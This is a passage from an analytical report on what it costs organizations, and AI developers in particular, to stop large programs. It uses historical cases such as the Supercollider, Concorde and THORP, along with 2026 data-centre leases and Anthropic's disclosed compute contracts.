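| 1990–91 | About $8.25 billion | The House passed a bill to cap federal spending at $5 billion and require foreign governments to pay 20 percent |
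| 1993 | At least $11 billion | Congress cancelled it |

Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* (2013) attributes the last increase partly to overheads and partly to a redesign of the magnets, which added about $2 billion. The project's leaders could have avoided the redesign by accepting a smaller, less powerful ring, but they refused. The early estimates had also left out about $1.1 billion, including the particle detectors, land and the Energy Department's own management costs, according to a later report by the department.

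The House first voted to end the collider project in the summer of 1992, by 232 to 181 according to Time's *The $2 Billion Hole*, but the Senate saved it. Congress then gave the project $100 million less than the project had requested, which delayed the work and raised the total cost. The House voted against the collider again in June 1993 and in October 1993. The American Physical Society's history *October 1993* gives the final House vote as 283 to 143. The collider's supporters in the Senate gave way, and President Clinton, who called the cancellation "a serious loss" to science, signed the bill on 29 October, according to Deseret News' *Clinton reluctantly kills super collider project* (1993).

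By then the federal government had spent $1.6 billion and Texas another $409 million. The money had paid for 14.5 miles of tunnel, 17 access shafts, some buildings and prototype magnets, which together made up about a fifth of the project.

This sunk capital gave the project little protection from cancellation because it had not reduced the cost to finish. After $2 billion had been spent, at least $9 billion remained to be paid, more than twice the 1987 estimate for the whole machine. Congress set aside $640 million to close the project, so finishing would cost at least $8.4 billion more than closing, and made sense only if the collider would be worth at least that much. If the 1987 estimate had held, only $2.4 billion would have remained, and finishing would have made sense for a collider worth about $1.8 billion.

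But few members of Congress were making this calculation. *Looking Back* (1993), an early assessment by the American Institute of Physics, lists the budget deficit, poor bookkeeping and the failure to attract foreign money among the reasons for the vote. Of the 113 first-term members who voted, 81 opposed the collider, and they had no past support for it to defend.

The same assessment compares the collider with the space station, which had many of the same problems but survived because it supported more jobs in more places. The collider's managers had placed about 20,000 orders in 46 states, worth less than $800 million in total, or about $40,000 each. Past contracts gave legislators little reason to defend the project unless their voters expected more work from it. Congress also funded the collider one year at a time, which gave it a convenient opportunity to withdraw every year. European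 governments often commit a fixed sum for the whole construction period instead.

The $640 million for closure was the same amount the administration had requested for construction that year. Stopping therefore saved no money in the first year, but it didn't require Congress to find more. AIP's *Congressional Language Terminating the SSC* (1993) reproduces the terms, which allowed staff up to 90 days' pay and help with moving, and required the Energy Department to plan how to get the most value from the assets. Texas wanted its money back and placed legal claims on almost every magnet and computer.

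Some assets were much easier to reuse than others. The laboratory's roughly 1,300 office computers would work anywhere, but the tunnel was useful only for the accelerator it had been curved to fit. A National Research Council committee proposed keeping about 100 specialists on the site, at $20–30 million a year, until somebody found a use for the magnet and computing facilities. It warned that this would be possible for only a few months because the best people were leaving. By 2013 a chemical manufacturer occupied the buildings, workers had filled in the shafts, and rainwater was collecting in the tunnel.

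### What an AI developer could resell

The collider's final cost estimate of $11 billion is small beside current spending on AI. According to measuredai (2026), a newsletter about data-centre infrastructure, Google's parent company, Alphabet, made capital investments of $52.5 billion in 2024 and $91.4 billion in 2025, and plans $195–205 billion for 2026. Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* (2026) reports that Meta expected in July to invest $130–145 billion this year. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI and exclude most of the companies' promised payments to suppliers in later years, which are contractual commitments more than sunk capital.

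How much of this a company could recover depends on what it bought.

| Asset | How long it stays useful | Who might take it over | What limits its price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and servers | Disputed, perhaps three to six years | Any AI or cloud company | Newer chips do more work for the same money and electricity |
| Buildings and cooling | Decades | Another data-centre operator | They cannot move, and their design suits one kind of equipment |
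| Power connections | As long as the site has a use | The site's next occupant | They are worth little away from the site, but a lot where the wait for power is long |
| Trained models | Until better ones appear, possibly within months | Another AI developer | Few buyers, and the seller may not want anyone else to have them |

Chips do well on two of Kermani and Ma's three features, since they are easy to move and many companies can use the same type, but they age quickly. Buildings last but cannot be moved. Some power equipment can be moved, such as a fuel cell, which makes electricity from gas without burning it, but a grid connection serves only one place.

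Nearly all these assets are specific to the industry more than to any one company. If a single developer stopped while demand for AI stayed high, rivals would probably compete for its chips and sites, and it might recover much of its money. If every developer stopped together, under a treaty or because the technology had disappointed, the likely buyers would all be selling. An agreement to stop together removes the fear of losing customers to rivals, but it lowers the salvage value of everyone's equipment. If a developer stopped alone because it thought the technology was too dangerous, selling its equipment would help the remaining developers build that technology.

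Published recovery rates for intangible assets, such as software and patents, are a poor guide to what a trained model would sell for. Kermani and Ma concluded that the growth of these assets had not much reduced what companies would fetch in liquidation. Payne, Mann and Sloan (2026) object that Kermani and Ma's recovery rates count proceeds from intangibles that never appeared on the balance sheet, but leave out what those intangibles cost to create. The objection matters for AI because companies generally record research as a running expense, so much of what a developer spends on training may never appear on the balance sheet.

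A finished model is also an extreme case of the cost-to-finish argument. The developer has already paid for the training, and selling access will cost little compared with the income it expects. To justify abandoning the model, a danger discovered at this stage has to outweigh almost the whole value of the model, whereas before training it would only have had to outweigh the expected profit. A developer that wants its safety tests to affect its decisions therefore has a financial reason to run as many as possible before the most expensive stage of training.

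### How fast chips lose value, and what idle ones cost

Companies spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it, and their estimates have become controversial. In its accounts for the first quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) lists servers and network equipment that cost $106 billion, with depreciation of $4.38 billion for the quarter. These figures imply a life of about six years. If the equipment lasted three years, the annual charge would double from about $17.5 billion to about $35 billion.

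Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that big technology companies were overstating their profits in this way. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, was releasing new products every two or three years, and Burry thought the technology companies' accounts should reflect that. Companies that rent out chips disagreed. Michael Intrator, chief executive of CoreWeave, said the same month that customers had booked all of its chips of a type introduced in 2020.

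Both could be right, because an old chip can still be worth using for simpler work after its resale price has collapsed. A chip's useful life matters for how a company reports its profits, but a developer considering an exit needs to know what a buyer would pay. Intrator's evidence also comes from a period when computing power was scarce, so it is a less reliable guide to resale prices if demand fell, which is when many developers would want to sell.

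The cost of a pause depends partly on how long chips remain useful. Suppose a developer leaves $10 billion of new chips idle for six months, and their value falls steadily to zero over their life. The pause costs about $0.8 billion in lost value if the chips last six years, or about $1.7 billion if they last three. Interest at 5 percent would add $250 million. The developer would save most of the electricity but would still pay for the building, security and maintenance.

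Keeping chips idle costs their owner the resale value they lose in the meantime. The depreciation charge in the accounts is only a rough guide to this loss, since it spreads out money already spent. If the resale price had already fallen close to zero, another idle year would lose very little, however large the charge. Newer chips have more value to lose, and switching them off does not prevent the loss, because they lose value mainly as better chips appear. After two idle years, a chip with a three-year life would have lost two-thirds of its value. Chips are therefore harder to mothball than the oil tankers in Dixit and Pindyck's example, which the owner can lay up until freight rates recover.

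A developer that stops only training could avoid some of this cost by renting out the chips it does not need to serve existing customers, though the obvious renters are its competitors.

### Meta's right to leave Hyperion

Some companies pay to avoid owning an asset for its whole life. One of the largest examples is Hyperion, a data-centre campus that Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Meta (2025) announced in October that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital would own 80 percent of the campus through a joint venture, and Meta would own the rest. The owners share the development cost of about $27 billion, which covers the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. Blue Owl's funds raised part of their share by selling bonds to investors such as PIMCO.

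Meta will rent the whole campus on four-year leases that start in 2029, with options to renew for up to 20 years in total. Bisnow, a property news service, notes that leases for data centres of this size usually last at least ten years. Meta has initially committed to pay about $12.3 billion over the four years, less than half the cost of the campus, and could leave in 2033.

Investors would not normally put up $27 billion for a tenant that might leave after four years, so Meta also gave the venture a residual value guarantee. If Meta gives up a lease during the first 16 years of operation and certain other conditions are met, it must pay the difference if the property's market value is below a guaranteed amount. That amount starts at about $28 billion across all the properties and declines over time.

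For example, suppose Meta leaves when the guaranteed amount is $20 billion. Meta pays nothing if the campus is then worth $22 billion, but pays $12 billion if it is worth $8 billion. In options terms, Meta has bought the right to leave and sold the venture a put option on the buildings.

This makes the right to leave most useful when Meta's reasons for leaving are specific to the company, such as falling behind rivals that would take the space. It is worth much less in a general slump or a coordinated halt, when Meta would want to leave and few other companies would want the campus. Meta considers a payment under the guarantee unlikely and has recorded no liability for one. It puts its maximum possible loss from the venture at $45.99 billion, including its investment, the lease payments and the full guarantee.

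The arrangement still gives Meta more freedom than a 20-year lease would. Meta can leave without a shortfall payment if the property keeps its value, and leaving gets cheaper over time because the guarantee declines. In July 2026 Meta announced a similar venture with the investment firm BlackRock for a campus in El Paso, Texas, with four-year leases, four options to extend and a guarantee of about $13 billion.

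### Withdrawals from data-centre projects in 2026

A company can also keep the option to withdraw by letting another firm start building before it commits. In several recent cases, a large technology company withdrew from a site or dropped the firm developing it, and the developer suffered most of the visible damage.

In October 2026, Microsoft confirmed that it had abandoned a deal to rent computing capacity from Nscale, a British start-up, at a planned data centre in Loughton, near London. *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Nscale had planned to install 23,040 Nvidia chips there by early 2027, but grid officials said they could not supply enough power until the 2030s. Microsoft kept its other contracts with Nscale. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026) mentions no termination payment, so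 it is unclear whether leaving cost Microsoft anything. Nscale lost the site's main customer while preparing to sell shares to the public. It says it remains committed to Loughton and is looking for other sources of power.

Google's Wyoming project changed developers. Crusoe, a data-centre builder, had been planning a very large campus near Cheyenne since July 2025. In June 2026 it announced that it had paused work "at the request of our customer" (Bloomberg Law, *Crusoe Touts 5 Gigawatts of Data Centers, Pauses Wyoming Site*, 2026). The local utility replied that the project had not paused and that Crusoe was no longer a partner. Torrence, Lim and colleagues reported in *Crusoe Pushed Aside at Wyoming AI Project After Google Concerns* (2026) that Google had been unhappy with the costs and timetable. By the end of June, Google had filed plans to develop the site itself, with four data-centre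 buildings instead of five.

Crusoe had prepared part of the site and obtained local approvals, but it had no signed agreement with a customer. It would lose that investment unless another company bought its interest, which Torrence and colleagues thought was more likely. Google had kept much of its spending recoverable. By 30 June it had advanced the utility $285 million for generating equipment, and the utility had to refund the money if the two did not reach a final agreement.

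Google was less free to abandon the fuel cells that would supply part of the power. American Electric Power, which bought them for about $2.65 billion, can require Google to buy them at cost plus roughly 10 percent if the deal fails. That would be about $2.9 billion based on the original purchase price, though Google could then use the fuel cells at another site.

Earlier in 2026, Oracle and OpenAI decided not to rent additional capacity from Crusoe in Abilene, Texas. Crusoe recovered because Microsoft wanted the same capacity and took it. Fermi, a company planning a huge campus in the Texas Panhandle, lost a prospective tenant in December 2025, and by April the project had stalled and investors had sued, according to Axios' *Trump-branded AI data center megaproject stalls, CEO departs* (2026).

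More developers may end up in Fermi's position. *Partner Pulling Out Doesn’t Slow Huge 2.7GW Cheyenne Project Jade Data Center* (Jean, 2026) cites Carson Kearl, an analyst at the energy data firm Enverus, who said that 80 to 85 percent of the projects Enverus tracks could be cancelled, mainly because there will not be enough chips to fill them. Announced projects are a poor measure of sunk capital, since many have no tenant and some have hardly begun.

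The companies that withdrew in these cases did so for commercial reasons, and they gave up planned capacity rather than data centres they were already using. None of them was ending its AI program, and in Cheyenne and Abilene the capacity they gave up or took over still went to a large technology company. These cases show that a tenant can leave a planned site cheaply when a developer has paid the early costs. They are much weaker evidence about a company that owns a finished data centre full of chips, because that company would have to find a buyer for the building and chips itself.

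## Contracts that must be paid after a program stops

A company that rents its data centres may have committed to years of rent, even though it has no buildings to sell at a loss. Anthropic is an extreme case. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by 30 June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). If it ended its program, its largest losses would come from contracts, and the size of those losses would depend on a handful of clauses.

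### The clauses that decide what stopping costs

Under English and American law, a buyer that breaks a commercial contract usually owes the supplier enough to make up for the lost deal, minus any loss the supplier could reasonably have avoided. If a developer agrees to rent computing capacity for 100 and then backs out, and the supplier rents the same capacity to somebody else for 60, the developer owes 40. Specific clauses in the contract can raise or lower that sum.

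A right of termination for convenience lets a party end a contract without giving a reason. The US government reserves this right in most of its contracts. When it uses the right, it pays for the work already done, including a reasonable profit, and for the supplier's costs in winding up. It does not pay the profit the supplier expected on the remaining work. Commercial buyers more often pay a fixed fee or keep paying through a notice period. If the supplier also has the right, the buyer can lose its supply at short notice.

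Termination for default lets one party end a contract when the other breaches it, usually after the party at fault has had time to fix the breach. A developer can use it only if the supplier breaches first, for example by delivering late. If the developer simply stops paying, the supplier can end the contract and claim its losses.

A take-or-pay clause requires the buyer to pay a minimum sum whether or not it uses the service. English and American courts have often treated that sum as the agreed price of having the supply available, rather than as compensation for breach of contract. The supplier may therefore have no duty to look for another customer, and the developer in the example could owe the full 100. Some contracts let the buyer use later what it has paid for but not taken, which makes a pause cheaper but doesn't help a buyer that stops for good.

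The developer may get some of the money back if it can assign the contract (transfer it to another company) or sublet the capacity while remaining responsible for the payments. If it can sublet for 60, its loss falls back to 40. Suppliers usually insist on approving either arrangement, however, and a supplier might refuse a tenant that competes with it.

Change-of-law clauses allocate the cost when a new law makes a contract illegal or more expensive to carry out. The burdened party may get a different price, a delay or a right to terminate. Force majeure clauses excuse a party that cannot perform because of events beyond its control. Neither normally covers a stop that the developer chooses. A developer could therefore owe the full minimum payment if its own board ordered a halt but much less if a government ordered the same halt, which gives a developer that wants to stop a financial reason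 to ask for a government order.

| Terms of the contract | Who holds the right | What a developer that chooses to stop loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No clause about stopping | Nobody | 40 |
| Termination for convenience, with a fee of 15 | Usually the buyer, sometimes both sides | 15 |
| Termination for default | The side that the other has failed | Nothing, but only if the supplier has failed first |
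| Take-or-pay | The supplier, which can claim the minimum | 100 |
| Take-or-pay, with a right to sublet | The buyer, usually with the supplier's consent | 40 |
| Take-or-pay, with a change-of-law clause | Often the side that the new law burdens | 100, because no law requires the stop |

### Concorde

Britain and France signed a treaty on 29 November 1962 to develop a supersonic airliner, later named Concorde, and to share the costs and work equally. The treaty had no clause allowing either country to withdraw. By most accounts, Britain had wanted it to be binding because it feared France would pull out.

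In the event, Britain was the one that wanted to leave. Harold Wilson's Labour government took office in October 1964 during a financial crisis, and within days it asked France to review the project. France wanted to continue, and the British government's lawyers advised that France could take Britain to the International Court of Justice. Wilson recalled in his memoir, *The Labour Government 1964–1970* (1971), that ministers expected the court to hold Britain responsible for half the cost if France went ahead alone. Britain would then have paid about as much as if it had stayed, without getting a share in the research or the aircraft. In January 1965 the government announced that it would continue.

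This kind of liability is worse than a fixed termination fee because it grows with the cost of the program. The original estimate was £150–170 million for both countries combined, and development eventually cost more than £1 billion. An overrun usually gives a partner more reason to leave, but here it would also have raised Britain's cost of leaving. As long as ministers believed the legal advice, the right to stop was worth nothing to them, however badly the program went.

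Nobody tested the advice in court, and the judges might have awarded less. Wilson also had a reason to stress the treaty, since it put the blame on the previous government. Ministers also worried about aircraft industry jobs and relations with France, so Britain might have continued even if the treaty had allowed withdrawal. The two countries could have ended the program together at any time, but Britain needed France's consent, and France had no reason to give it for little in return.

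### THORP

Contracts with customers made it expensive to stop the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP), at Sellafield in north-west England. The plant dissolved used nuclear fuel to recover uranium and plutonium. British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), a state-owned company, proposed it in the 1970s, when power companies expected uranium to run short and planned new reactors that would run on plutonium. Parliament approved the plant in 1978 after a public inquiry. BNFL then signed contracts to reprocess about 7,000 tonnes of fuel in its first ten years of operation. Around two-thirds would come from abroad, mostly from Japan and Germany, and customers paid for much of the construction in advance.

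By the time BNFL finished the plant in 1992, uranium was cheap and Britain was giving up on plutonium-fuelled reactors. Opening the plant would contaminate it with radioactive material and make it far more expensive to dismantle, so the last chance to stop at a moderate cost was before it opened. The government held two rounds of consultation and then allowed the plant to open in 1994.

The contracts were among the strongest arguments for opening the reprocessing plant. Customers had agreed to pay BNFL's costs plus a profit, and BNFL expected to make about £500 million over ten years. If it cancelled the plant, it would lose that income and face claims from customers that had paid in advance and had few other places to send their fuel. BNFL could also cite its full order book as proof of demand, although customers had placed most of the orders more than a decade earlier and might not have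 placed them again.

William Walker, a British scholar of nuclear policy, called this entrapment in *Nuclear Entrapment* (1999). In Walker's account, BNFL, the British government and the foreign power companies had made commitments to one another that kept the project going after its original purpose had disappeared.

This does not prove that BNFL made a mistake by its own standards, since the plant was already built. The contracts could also have been renegotiated. Sadnicki, Barker and MacKerron argued in *THORP: The Case for Contract Renegotiation* (1999) that BNFL and its customers could both save money by storing the fuel instead of reprocessing it and sharing the savings. BNFL kept reprocessing. In 2005 staff discovered a serious leak that stopped work for a long period, and the plant closed in 2018 after processing about 9,300 tonnes.

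### Germany's nuclear phase-out

A government that orders a stop can also owe money, and the amount depends on what it promised earlier. Germany's government agreed with the power companies in 2000 to phase out nuclear energy, and a 2002 law put the agreement into effect. The law gave each reactor a fixed allowance of electricity it could still generate, based on about 32 years of operation. Owners could transfer these allowances between reactors. The law set no closing dates, and the companies accepted it without compensation.

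In December 2010 a new government under Angela Merkel increased the allowances, which extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. The Fukushima accident in Japan happened three months later. Merkel's government had the oldest reactors switched off within days, and in the summer of 2011 parliament withdrew the extra allowances. It closed eight reactors for good and set closing dates for the other nine, the last in 2022.

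The companies sued. In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the phase-out as a whole, ruling that the state had not expropriated the companies, because it had restricted how they used their property without taking it over. But it found two faults in the law. The fixed closing dates prevented RWE and Vattenfall from using up their 2002 allowances in their own reactors, and the law did not compensate owners that had relied on the extension and invested in their reactors between December 2010 and March 2011.

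Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018, but in 2020 the court ruled that the law had never taken effect and would have been inadequate anyway. Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns, had also brought a claim before an international arbitration tribunal under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.4 billion to settle all the disputes. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million. The last three reactors closed on 15 April 2023, a few months late because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had caused an energy shortage.

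Most of the money therefore compensated the companies for allowances that the state had granted in 2002 and then made unusable. Very little was for the 2010 extension. The state could have avoided much of the cost by letting some reactors close later. The companies also paid about €24 billion into a state fund for nuclear waste in 2017, but this was not an exit cost, since they would have owed money for the waste whenever the reactors closed. A company that stops by its own choice has no comparable claim against the state and must bear its own losses.

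### What Anthropic has promised its suppliers

Anthropic had to describe its largest contracts to investors before selling shares to the public in November 2026. The table's figures for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come from the amended filing of 2 November, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The figures for Broadcom and xAI are older and come from a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September, as described in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

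| Supplier | Sum | Period | How Anthropic can leave early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google commits a material breach and does not fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon commits such a breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft commits such a breach, or for capacity it has not delivered |
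| Broadcom, for leased chips | About $161.2 billion | Not stated | Only in case of default |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Through 2029 | Mostly on 90 days' notice |

Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay. Anthropic told investors about the largest one: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." The Amazon terms are similar. The three minimums total $276.2 billion, or about $34 billion a year by Sean's calculation. Almost every exception depends on a failure by the supplier, and none would help if Anthropic simply decided to stop. The exception for undelivered capacity is the most likely to matter, because Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving late.

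Anthropic can postpone some of its payments to Broadcom. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes an agreement under which Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent for chips. The interest rate is 9 percent, or 13 percent on debt issued during what the agreement calls a breach period. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it in cash. At 9 percent, $10 billion of postponed rent would grow to about $13.1 billion in three years. Postponing rent helps a company that expects higher revenue later, but if the company then stopped its program, it would owe more than if it had paid the rent on time.

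Anthropic's agreement with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is much easier to leave. xAI is now part of SpaceX, and Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's share-sale filing from May. Under the terms at that time, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore leave for about $3.75 billion, compared with about $45 billion for three years of payments. SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic, could also end the agreement and use the capacity for its own models.

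### Why the published totals differ

Journalists and investors have published at least five totals for Anthropic's commitments. The totals differ because Anthropic kept signing contracts and because each one includes different things.

| Total | Based on | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $518 billion | Confidential draft, September | Spending with six partners over about a decade |
| Up to $750 billion | Filing of 26 October | At least $475 billion of cloud services, plus chip leases |
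| About $800 billion | The same filing | A rounded figure for all computing commitments |
| $895.4 billion | Amendment of 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, including some signed after 30 September |
| $900.9 billion | Amendment of 10 November | Purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing |

The $518 billion total equals the September figures for the five suppliers in the previous table, plus $20 billion of capacity from the chip company AMD. In September, the minimums were $111.1 billion for Google and $31.4 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic called the total a minimum, but it includes the maximum that xAI could receive. Anthropic also told investors that about 80 percent of the total was either non-cancellable or payable regardless of usage, which is almost exactly the combined share of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom.

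The October totals come from Mowshowitz and from Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had left the overall sum blank in that filing, so readers had to calculate it. Anthropic supplied the sum in the November amendments.

The best figure for Anthropic's compute commitments is $900.9 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, and expects nearly all of the remainder between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic filed a third amendment on 17 November. Two days later, Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, still put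 the commitments at $900 billion, with $70 billion due within a year.

Even the newest total differs from what Anthropic would owe if it stopped. It includes agreements that the company could cancel, and it counts a dollar due in 2040 the same as a dollar due now. At 5 percent interest, a company could cover $10 billion due in 14 years by setting aside about $5 billion today. But the total may leave out spending that Anthropic already expects. Sean notes that the company's table of obligations on 2 November did not include the further $125–150 billion it estimates it will spend on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031.

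A reasonable lower estimate of what Anthropic cannot cancel is about $437 billion, combining the November minimums for the three cloud companies with the September figure for Broadcom. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), based on an investor newsletter's list of contracts, gives a similar figure of $441.7 billion, plus another $218 billion that Anthropic can partly cancel.

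Anthropic is in no immediate danger of missing these payments. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, a total of about $93.5 billion, nearly all of it for the company. This does not establish how long Anthropic could keep paying without new models.

### Customers can leave sooner than Anthropic can

Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it much less than it has committed to pay its suppliers. Kahn reports that about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion, came from businesses that pay by usage. Many contracts let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had not yet delivered, a little over 1 percent of its latest total commitments to suppliers.

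This mismatch makes it harder for a company to afford a halt to sales, and means it must grow rapidly to pay its bills. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

But the same mismatch leaves Anthropic freer than BNFL was in one respect, because it owes its customers little future service. That may be changing, as Kahn reports that Anthropic has been offering lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums and no right to cancel. Such contracts would provide steadier income to pay suppliers, but a developer that stopped selling would have to break them. Anthropic has not publicly described the terms that would determine whether these customers could claim compensation if it withdrew a model for safety reasons.

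### OpenAI and other developers

Less is known about the contracts of Anthropic's competitors. AIStockWire compares the largest buyers of computing power, but it counts contracts at face value, including maximum amounts that a buyer may never reach.

| Buyer | Signed computing contracts | Cancellation terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $730.4 billion | Mostly undisclosed |
| Anthropic | $671.5 billion | Anthropic cannot cancel $441.7 billion |
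| Microsoft | $70.9 billion | None identified as non-cancelable |
| Meta | $65.2 billion | None identified as non-cancelable |

Oracle (about $300 billion) and Microsoft ($250 billion) account for about three-quarters of OpenAI's total. OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public and has published no filing like Anthropic's, so outsiders do not know whether it owes these sums regardless of use, what it would pay to leave, or whether it could transfer the capacity to another company. The table does not establish that OpenAI is freer to stop than Anthropic, since the difference may only reflect what each has had to disclose.

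The totals are uncertain. AIStockWire's figure for Anthropic is about $230 billion below the company's own, so its figure for OpenAI may be incomplete too. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a much higher number, about $1.4 trillion over eight years, but it apparently included plans that were not yet contracts. Nvidia, for example, warned its shareholders that month that it might never sign a final agreement for its planned deal with OpenAI.

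OpenAI depends heavily on one supplier, Microsoft, which is also one of its investors. Cape Fear Advisors calculate in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that about 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue, in the accounts they examined, went to Microsoft. Microsoft, Meta and Google build many of their own data centres, so their signed contracts show only a small part of what stopping would cost them.

Anthropic's disclosures also have gaps. In October it filed its chip lease and several financing agreements, with many prices and targets blacked out. Rijo's list of the filed contracts does not include the cloud agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so the public cannot check their terms on subletting or changes in the law. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its business partners' filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which both sides had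 named. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, but only Akamai had named the other company in its filings.

### Why developers sign, and how they might get out

Developers have good commercial reasons to accept these terms. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term commitments, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable power under multi-year contracts. It attributed most of its $567 million operating loss that quarter to this spending and a donation program. Long contracts also protect a developer from losing capacity to a competitor, which could happen under the xAI agreement.

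Reserving computing capacity early has worked well for Anthropic so far. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that the company's computing and infrastructure costs fell from about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 percent of revenue a year later, because revenue grew faster than the cost of the capacity it had already reserved. If revenue fell, those costs would take up a larger share of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans for growth near the tenth percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand is weak. This is a sensible precaution against weak sales, but stopping the program would probably reduce revenue far more than an ordinary bad year would.

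A developer could also try to renegotiate. If demand for computing power is high, a supplier may be willing to take capacity back and rent it to someone else at a higher price. Some of Anthropic's suppliers have a further reason to compromise because they own part of the company. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares without ordinary voting rights, held mainly by strategic business partners. Those partners would lose money on their shares if their own claims ruined the company. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* reports that Google and Broadcom have agreed to absorb part of lenders' losses if Anthropic or Fluidstack, a data-centre company, stops paying. Google and Broadcom might therefore prefer a smaller payment to a default.

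These incentives have limits. A supplier that owns shares in Anthropic may prefer to help it keep training, for example by postponing payments, because the shares would lose much of their value if Anthropic gave up its main business. Lenders that financed the chips may have to approve any change to the contract, and they have no reason to accept less than they are owed while a guarantor can pay them.

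A developer that stopped training but kept selling could use the computing capacity to serve its existing models, but it would need many more customers. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026. That is only about a quarter of its total computing and infrastructure costs, which Zinner's percentage implies were about $9 billion. To use the rest of the capacity, Anthropic would have to sell almost four times as much of its existing service while rivals released better models, and new leases would add still more capacity.

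Subletting could cover some of the shortfall if suppliers allowed it, but it works worst for the longest commitments. Global Data Center Hub notes that some of Anthropic's power agreements run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. A tenant taking over the site would need to install new chips several times to use the power for the full term.

Bankruptcy sets an outer limit on what a company can lose. Under Chapter 11, an American company can reject contracts it no longer wants, and suppliers then join the other creditors in claiming damages from whatever money is available. Shareholders could lose everything, but the contracts would not force the company to continue the program. For a developer that stopped because its models were dangerous, the larger problem would be keeping control of them, because creditors would want the company to sell its most valuable assets for as much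 as possible, and these could include the weights of the models it had stopped developing.

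## Why organizations continue after bad news

A long contract or a building that can't be sold can make it sensible for a developer to continue a disappointing program. But organizations also continue programs when they would be better off stopping. Putting more into a program after bad news is called escalation of commitment. It can be a good decision, because a program in trouble may still be worth finishing, and much of the research is about how to distinguish good escalation from bad.

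Organizations can continue a program after bad news for several reasons, which call for different remedies. A board can replace a manager who wants to justify an earlier decision. But if the program survives because a senator's voters depend on it, the new manager will face the same pressure.

### Responsibility for the original decision

Most of this research grew out of one experiment. In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 students to make financial decisions for an imaginary company. Some first gave $10 million to one of its two divisions, while others read that another financial officer had already made that choice. All the students then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or got worse. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

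*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment online with 400 people and nearly the same materials. The table compares how much of the $20 million participants gave to the division chosen first.

| Who made the first choice, and how it turned out | Staw, 1976 ($ million) | Dhanda and colleagues ($ million) |
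| --- | --- | --- |
| The participant, badly | 13.07 | 8.41 |
| The participant, well | 9.18 | 11.49 |
| Someone else, badly | 9.43 | 6.99 |
| Someone else, well | 8.35 | 9.02 |

In Staw's experiment, people who had themselves chosen a division that then failed gave it nearly two-thirds of the new money, more than any other group did. Staw explained this as self-justification, meaning that investing more let them keep believing their first decision was sound.

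The replication supports only part of this. Responsibility again increased funding, with a standardised difference (d) of 0.41 standard deviations between the group averages, compared with 0.49 in the original. But this time people gave more to a division that had done well (d = 0.53), while Staw's participants had given more to one that had done badly. The self-justification theory also predicts that responsibility matters more after bad news than after good news, but Dhanda and colleagues found no sign of this.

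People in the replication who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it less than half of the money, but they cut its share less than people who had inherited the choice. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because participants who picked a division, unlike those who inherited the choice, presumably thought it was the better one, and five bad years need not have changed their minds completely.

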